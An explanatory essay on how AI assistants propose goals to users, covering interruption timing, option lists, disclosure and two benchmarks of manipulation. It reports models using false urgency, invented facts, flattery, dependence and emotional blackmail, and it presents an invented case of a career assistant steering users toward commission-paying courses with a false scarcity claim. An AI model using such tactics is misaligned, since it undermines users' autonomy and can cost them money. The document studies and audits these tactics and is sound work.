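Unprompted suggestions can help with the "blank page" problem of not knowing what to ask. A participant in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) also described this problem. The researchers, from Cornell University and Google DeepMind, built a text editor with "thought partners", AI helpers that offered suggestions as people wrote. Users gave each partner a role, such as finding evidence or challenging an argument, and chose when it should offer suggestions.

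Sixteen employees of a large software company used the editor for a week, mostly to write about subjects they chose, and received 1,100 suggestions. They rated the help 8.1 out of 10. The study had no comparison group, and all 16 people already used AI for writing, so it is better evidence of how people who are willing to use AI handle suggestions than of whether suggestions improve their work.

People also seem to accept much of the advice they didn't request. *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) studied how 305 people reacted to assistants with different degrees of initiative in 23 everyday scenarios. Participants widely accepted soft paternalism, or guiding people for their own good while leaving them the choice. They consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own, even though they didn't always think such actions reduced their autonomy. Developers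 therefore can't assume that an assistant has permission to act just because users don't see the action as a threat to their autonomy.

These results support offering suggestions, at least on everyday matters. For larger subjects, an assistant could ask once whether the user wants ideas about, say, their career. But people who have never considered a new career have little reason to say yes, even though some of them would gain the most.

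### When to interrupt

An, in *When Should the Agent Speak?*, a survey of research on timing, organises the subject around a single rule. An assistant should step in only if the expected benefit of acting exceeds the expected cost of interrupting. If a suggestion has probability p of being useful, is worth B when it is, and costs C in lost attention, the simplest version of the rule is

pB > C.

Suppose a reminder saves the user 20 minutes when it is useful and takes one minute of concentration either way. The assistant should give the reminder if it has a 10% chance of being useful, because the expected saving is two minutes, but not if the chance is 3%, because the expected saving is then only 36 seconds.

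The rule works badly for goals because nobody knows B. If a developer decides that a better career is worth 10,000 minutes, a suggestion with a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping has an expected benefit of ten minutes, so the rule could allow the assistant to interrupt the user throughout the day. The developer would do better to cap the number of unprompted goal suggestions, perhaps at one a month, regardless of the rule's result.

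It is also hard to learn from data when to suggest a goal. As An explains, health apps can vary the timing of their prompts at random and measure a validated short-term outcome. A general assistant has no such outcome to measure, so developers have no agreed reward for training its timing. Clicks would be easy to use instead, but training on them would teach the assistant to make suggestions when people are most likely to say yes, which may be when they are tired or upset.

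In the writing study, the editor checked whether to make a suggestion when someone paused, finished a sentence or selected some text. People ignored 64% of the suggestions made after a pause, 56% of those after a sentence and 35% of those after a selection. A writer who pauses may be stuck or may be thinking, while selecting text is closer to asking for help.

Waiting also protects the user's own thinking, since biased autocomplete worked by filling the pauses in which people would otherwise have decided what to say. But an assistant can wait too long. One participant in the writing study was annoyed when no partner appeared at a good moment, and a career suggestion is of little use once someone has signed a contract.

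### Asking for the user's own ideas first

Before showing the soil science student ten projects, an assistant could ask for two of the student's own project ideas. The student could then compare the list with those ideas, and an auditor would have a record of what the student wanted beforehand. Asking first might also keep projects across the field more varied, because each conversation would start from a different place, but nobody has tested this with research projects.

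Participants in the writing study did something similar when they set up their partners. Some imagined the finished piece and worked out what expertise it needed, while others listed the difficulties they usually had. Both groups had thought about their aims before any suggestion arrived. The goal-writing experiments also support this approach, since people felt more committed to goals they had written themselves.

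Answering the questionnaire takes effort, which is probably why many people abandoned it in the career-coaching trial. Fewer would quit if it took two minutes and had a button for skipping the question, but people without any ideas, who are the easiest to influence, would press the button.

### How many options, and how varied

A single recommendation is quick to read, but users may take it for the only sensible choice. A list lets them compare. The list is better kept short because goals need more explanation than simple consumer products, and four goals, each with its main drawback, will fill a phone screen. Experiments haven't found that long lists generally put people off.

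The variety of a list matters more than its length. Ten projects on bacteria and drought give the student less choice than three on different organisms. Having the model draft distinct titles first, as Deng and colleagues did, would help. But a varied list will contain more goals that suit the user badly, so a developer who counts accepted suggestions may see the count fall and conclude that the list has got worse.

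The assistant should include carrying on as before among the options. It should show all the options together, because a sequence of questions like the one that led Tomasz to a photography course can favour the owner's choice even if it contains no false statements.

### Stating reasons and interests

Each suggestion in the writing study began by describing what the writer seemed to be doing. Participants liked this because it let them check whether the partner had understood them, and one said it made them confident that the suggestion would be relevant. But such a description can also make people confident in a bad suggestion. When an assistant suggests goals, naming the evidence is safer. If it explains that it is proposing forestry because the user complained in March about being indoors, the user can reply that they complained only because the heating had broken.

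The assistant should also give the strongest reason against the goal and say who earns money if the user accepts the goal. "Sponsored" labels did little to weaken persuasion in the bookshop experiment, so developers shouldn't rely on disclosure alone. Users also tend to skip long disclosures, which is a reason to put one sentence about the money next to the suggestion and leave the details for those who want them.

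Zhang and colleagues worded suggestions as questions, and participants generally preferred this because it left the decision to them. But a question doesn't help much if the user lacks the knowledge to answer it. One participant pointed out that if you have missed something because you've never heard of it, someone has to tell you about it. Asking the receptionist "Have you thought about other careers?" would not have led her to nursing. In such cases, the assistant should name the option and then ask what the user thinks.

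Making customers feel in control can also benefit the seller. Syracuse University's *Sense of Autonomy Enhances Consumer Decision Making with AI* describes a trial in a clothes shop with a large touchscreen mirror that scanned customers and recommended outfits. When the shop's messages stressed that the AI was only offering help, customers bought more and were more satisfied, and they may well have chosen better clothes.

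### Who writes the final goal

The editor in the writing study had a button that let a partner insert text into the document. People used it for 22% of suggestions and kept 84% of the text it produced. They used it most after selecting a passage, when they often knew what they wanted to say but couldn't find the words. They were more reluctant to use it when a partner was meant to make them reconsider something. One participant argued that the button shouldn't always be available, because people would get into the habit of clicking it and explore less.

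Setting a goal probably works best when the user writes the outcome in their own words and the assistant helps with the requirements. For instance, the assistant could ask whether the receptionist has a date in mind, making clear that she doesn't need one. This takes time and produces untidier goals than a model would write. It is also unfair to people who find writing hard, but they could speak instead, or choose among several drafts and change them.

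Writing the goal down doesn't prove that it came from the user. A participant in the writing study said that a partner's suggestion about a software fault became "kind of my idea". The assistant should keep a visible note of where each goal came from, so the user can look it up a year later.

### Declining and revisiting

In the writing study, a suggestion first appeared as a small tag beside the text, which faded after 15 seconds if the writer kept typing. People let 58% of the tags fade and found them unobtrusive. Someone may miss a suggestion they would have wanted, so an assistant should keep a list of past ones. It should treat a faded tag as neither acceptance nor refusal, and after a clear refusal it shouldn't raise the goal again with a different argument unless the user's circumstances change.

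Users also need an easy way to drop a goal they have accepted. After a month, the assistant could ask whether to keep the goal, change it or drop it, and make all three equally easy. It also needs a default for people who don't reply. Letting the goal lapse will make some users lose one they still value, while continuing it will keep reminding others about one they no longer want. Lapsing seems better for a large goal before the user has paid for anything. Once a course has started, stopping the reminders could do more harm than continuing them.

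### HumanAgencyBench

A developer can follow all of this advice and still release an assistant that behaves badly, so someone has to test it. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future through their actions. It tests six behaviours that should support agency, with 500 tests of each. One language model invented and filtered the users' messages. The table gives average scores for 25 models.

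| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial missing information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepts a user's unusual value and works with it | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Corrects a false statement without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guides the user without giving the answer | 33.5% |
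| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become, say, a partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Another model, OpenAI's o3, graded each reply by deducting points from 10. In one test, a student asked for help with a statistics problem but not for the answer. One model's reply lost 7 points for giving the answer, 5 for a method that needed no thought from the student, 4 for asking no guiding questions and 2 for offering no direction for further learning. These deductions totaled 18, so the reply scored zero, the lowest possible mark. Another model's reply suggested a small experiment, asked questions about it and kept all 10 points.

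The second and fourth behaviours in the table are the most relevant to goals. Anthropic's models scored 59.5% for deferring important decisions, the best of any developer, but 25.1% for avoiding value manipulation, the worst. xAI's models scored 17.8% and 52.0%. An assistant can therefore leave a decision to the user while steering the user towards its own idea of what the decision should achieve.

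The low score may not always indicate steering. In these tests, the user cares greatly about something like palindromes and would give up money or another ordinary benefit for it, and a friend would probably ask once whether the user was sure. Sturgeon and colleagues chose odd values to avoid triggering the models' safety training. Career changers usually have more familiar values, so the results may not apply to them.

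The benchmark also can't test unrequested suggestions or pressure that builds over a month, because each test has only one message and one reply. It rewards clarifying questions on the assumption that they only reveal users' goals, but they can also introduce new ones. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Sturgeon and colleagues intend the benchmark as a diagnostic tool and warn developers against training models to score well on it.

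### CogManip

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests longer conversations. The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios, 200 of them about life planning. Each gives a simulated user a personality, some psychological weaknesses and a dilemma. The user and the assistant talk for four turns, and a judge then scores the assistant from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies, including false urgency, invented facts, fake authority and encouraging dependence. These scores are added to give a total out of 150.

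Four of the thirteen models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2, had average scores above 30. Life planning was among the three scenario types with the highest scores, all above 26.5, and a typical conversation in these three types involved more than five strategies. Flattery was much more common than flat denial of facts, which never appeared.

Models tended to frame the issue early in a conversation, invent facts or authorities in the middle, and use dependence and emotional blackmail towards the end. An audit that stops after one reply would therefore miss most of the emotional pressure.

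Instructions strongly affected one of the two models that Yue and colleagues examined further. When they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to pursue outcomes such as steering users to an option or making them more dependent, its average score for encouraging dependence rose by 0.70 points. When they told it to be objective and respect autonomy, the score fell by 1.41 points. Neither kind of instruction had much effect on how well GPT-5.4's simulated users kept their own judgement. Auditors should therefore test the finished product with its real instructions, because results for the underlying model may not apply to it.

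### When models grade models

Both benchmarks use a language model to judge what counts as agency or manipulation. Sturgeon and colleagues checked their model judge by having 468 people grade 900 replies. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The model judge's agreement with the average person was 0.58, whereas individuals' agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. Different model judges agreed with each other more closely, at 0.72 to 0.80.

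This shows that the judge was consistent and fairly close to common opinion, but not that it was right. Models trained on similar text may share a mistake. If they all treat a professional career as an obvious improvement on warehouse work, they will all give high marks to a suggestion to retrain.

CogManip has a more serious problem because GPT-4o both played the user in every conversation and judged the conversations. Yue and colleagues report a correlation of −0.89 between the manipulation score and the user's resistance, but a judge that finds a conversation manipulative may also be inclined to say that the user gave in. The judge could also read the assistant's private reasoning, which a real user can't. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models tested, wrote most of the scenarios. Human annotators scored 1,680 of the conversations, but none of the conversations involved a real person making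 a decision about their own life.

Even a good judge raises many false alarms when steering is rare. Suppose an assistant steers users in 1% of 100,000 conversations, and the judge catches 90% of those cases while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It will flag 900 conversations with steering and 4,950 without, so only about 15% of its flags will be correct. An auditor can estimate the judge's detection and false-alarm rates by planting some conversations in which a model has secret instructions to steer and others with no steering, then checking which ones the judge flags. People with relevant experience, such as careers advisers, should then read a sample of the flagged conversations and a sample of the others.

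### What company policies require

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI introduced a new version, organised around five values, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of these values, human agency, as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

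According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT may raise overlooked consequences and help a user reflect, for example before they send an angry email. But it should not act on a guess about what the user would choose after more thought as if the user had already chosen it. Mowshowitz adds that GPT should check with the user when it sees a new opportunity they might want. Under these rules, an assistant may mention nursing to the receptionist but may not apply to a college for her just because it expects her to be grateful.

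Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. A sensible career suggestion that also earns a commission is one such case.

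Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules with the emphasis on character in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The version published in January 2026 allows Claude to influence people with evidence, good arguments, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest. It forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, Anthropic regards that as a sign that something has gone wrong. The constitution also accepts users' reliance on Claude if they would endorse it on reflection.

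Ordinary goal suggestions are compatible with both documents. Neither limits how often an assistant may propose a goal or how many people may receive the same one, and an outsider can't enforce either document.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. As adopted, the ban covers subliminal techniques, which work outside a person's awareness, and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. It applies only if several further conditions hold:

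- The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban, with a similar harm threshold, covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Under the Act's preamble, common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

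Most goal suggestions fall well outside these bans. Openly suggesting that someone train for a half marathon doesn't deceive them or impair their judgement. Even a misleading suggestion may not be banned if the harm is small or hard to prove, as when an assistant sends thousands of students to the same fashionable topic. A system that used false claims to push people in debt towards expensive courses would be much closer to what the bans cover.

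The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban applies whether or not significant harm results. The Act's examples include giving one choice more prominence and repeatedly asking for a choice the user has already made. But the Act defines online platforms as services that store users' content and spread it to the public, which a private conversation with an assistant doesn't normally involve. The ban also excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers.

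Consumer law applies to assistants when a purchase is involved, and prohibits misleading claims and some kinds of false urgency. A suggestion to write a novel or move to the coast involves no seller, so it usually falls outside that law. So for most goals, an assessor has to rely on the tests of legitimate influence and on evidence about what the assistant does.

### A worked assessment

Suppose an Irish company runs a free career-planning assistant called Fernway, and colleges pay the company a commission when a user enrols. The assistant, its users and all the figures that follow are invented.

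The assessor starts with a conversation. Declan, a warehouse supervisor in Cork, writes that he wants to earn more without moving house. Fernway asks whether he likes numbers, and he mentions that he does the stock counts. Fernway then tells him that data analysts earn well and that places on the spring course are filling quickly, and offers to draft a plan. He agrees, and the plan's first line is "Qualify as a data analyst by June". Declan supplied the aim of higher pay and the requirement to stay in Cork, while Fernway added the occupation, the course and the deadline.

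To find out how much difference this makes, the assessor randomly assigns 3,000 new users to three equal groups. The first uses Fernway as it is. The second uses a neutral version, which runs on an earlier model, has no commercial instructions and sets out the reasons for and against each goal. The third uses no assistant. Three months later, the assessor asks everyone to describe their career goals, then tells them about the commission and the course's drop-out rate, and asks again.

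| Number of people out of 1,000 | Fernway | Neutral version | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want to become a data analyst | 180 | 90 | 60 |
| Have enrolled on a data course | 80 | 30 | 20 |
| Still want to be an analyst once they know the facts | 99 | 72 | 50 |

Fernway raised the share of would-be analysts from 9% to 18% compared with the neutral version, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. Of those 90 extra people per 1,000, only 27 remained once everyone knew the facts. The neutral version produced 30 more would-be analysts per 1,000 than in the group without an assistant, and 22 of them remained, as one would expect of ideation. Users rated their satisfaction at 4.2 out of 5 with Fernway and 4.1 with the neutral version, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the difference.

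Next comes the incentive check. The assessor replays 2,000 old conversations and records which goal each version suggests first.

| First suggestion | Commission | Fernway | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis course | €300 | 41% | 17% |
| Bookkeeping certificate | €120 | 22% | 15% |
| Promotion with the current employer | None | 12% | 34% |
| Apprenticeship | None | 6% | 13% |

Fernway favours goals that earn its company money. Without its commercial instructions, the current model still suggests data analysis first in 33% of conversations, so the instructions account for 8 of the 24 extra percentage points and the change of model for the other 16. The company's records suggest that the model's share came from how it was trained and selected. The company had rewarded the model when users started a plan within a week, and had released the version, out of five, that sold the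 most courses. Some of the 16 points could have a more legitimate cause, such as newer information about wages, but that alone would hardly explain why Fernway put promotion first only about a third as often as the neutral version did.

The assessor can now apply each test of legitimate influence.

| Test | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Fails | Only the terms of service mention the commission |
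| Leading astray | Fails for some users | In 31% of cases, Fernway's own records rate analysis a poor match |
| Indifference to reasons | Fails | The company chose the version for its sales |
| Exploiting weaknesses | Fails | The colleges had set no limit on places, so the urgency was false |
| Better off as judged by themselves | Not shown | Most of the extra interest vanished once people knew the facts |
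| Awareness of the change | Passes so far | 84% of would-be analysts name Fernway as the source of the idea |
| Control over later goals | Passes in part | Users can delete a plan, but colleges keep the fee after two weeks |

Fernway steers its users, and under most of the accounts this would also count as manipulation. The false claim about places probably breaks consumer law. Whether the AI Act's ban applies would depend on how significant the harm is. A lost fee of €2,400 might be significant for someone in debt but not for someone with savings.

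The redesign starts with the financial incentive to steer users, because better wording would leave it in place. The company stops using enrolments and started plans in training and release decisions, and returns to the earlier model. Fernway asks users for two ideas of their own, then shows four different goals together, including progress in their present job. It lists each goal's main drawback and any commission beside it. The company also removes the claim about places. Users write the goal themselves, and a link to a paid course appears a week later if they still want it.

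In a second trial, 10% of users want to become data analysts, close to the neutral version's 9%. Enrolments fall from 80 per 1,000 users to 35, which cuts the commission from €24,000 to €10,500. The drawback for users is that fewer end up with any career goal (48%, down from 57%). Some of the people this affects avoided a poor plan, but others may have needed the encouragement.

The new Fernway also checks in every month, asking what users have completed and congratulating them on each certificate. Suppose these messages make people care more about formal qualifications, by 0.05 points a month on a scale from 0 to 10. After three months, the change is 0.15 points. If people's answers typically vary by about 2 points, a trial with 1,000 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.25 points, so a three-month audit would probably miss the change. After two years,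 the change is 1.2 points, and some users are turning down good jobs that don't come with a certificate.

No single message caused the change, and the company earns nothing from most of the certificates, so it would not find the change by reviewing conversation logs or checking incentives. Users would probably also approve of their new view. To detect the change, the company would have to withhold the monthly messages from a random group for at least a year. By then the difference between the groups would be 0.6 points, which the company could detect with about 175 people in each group.
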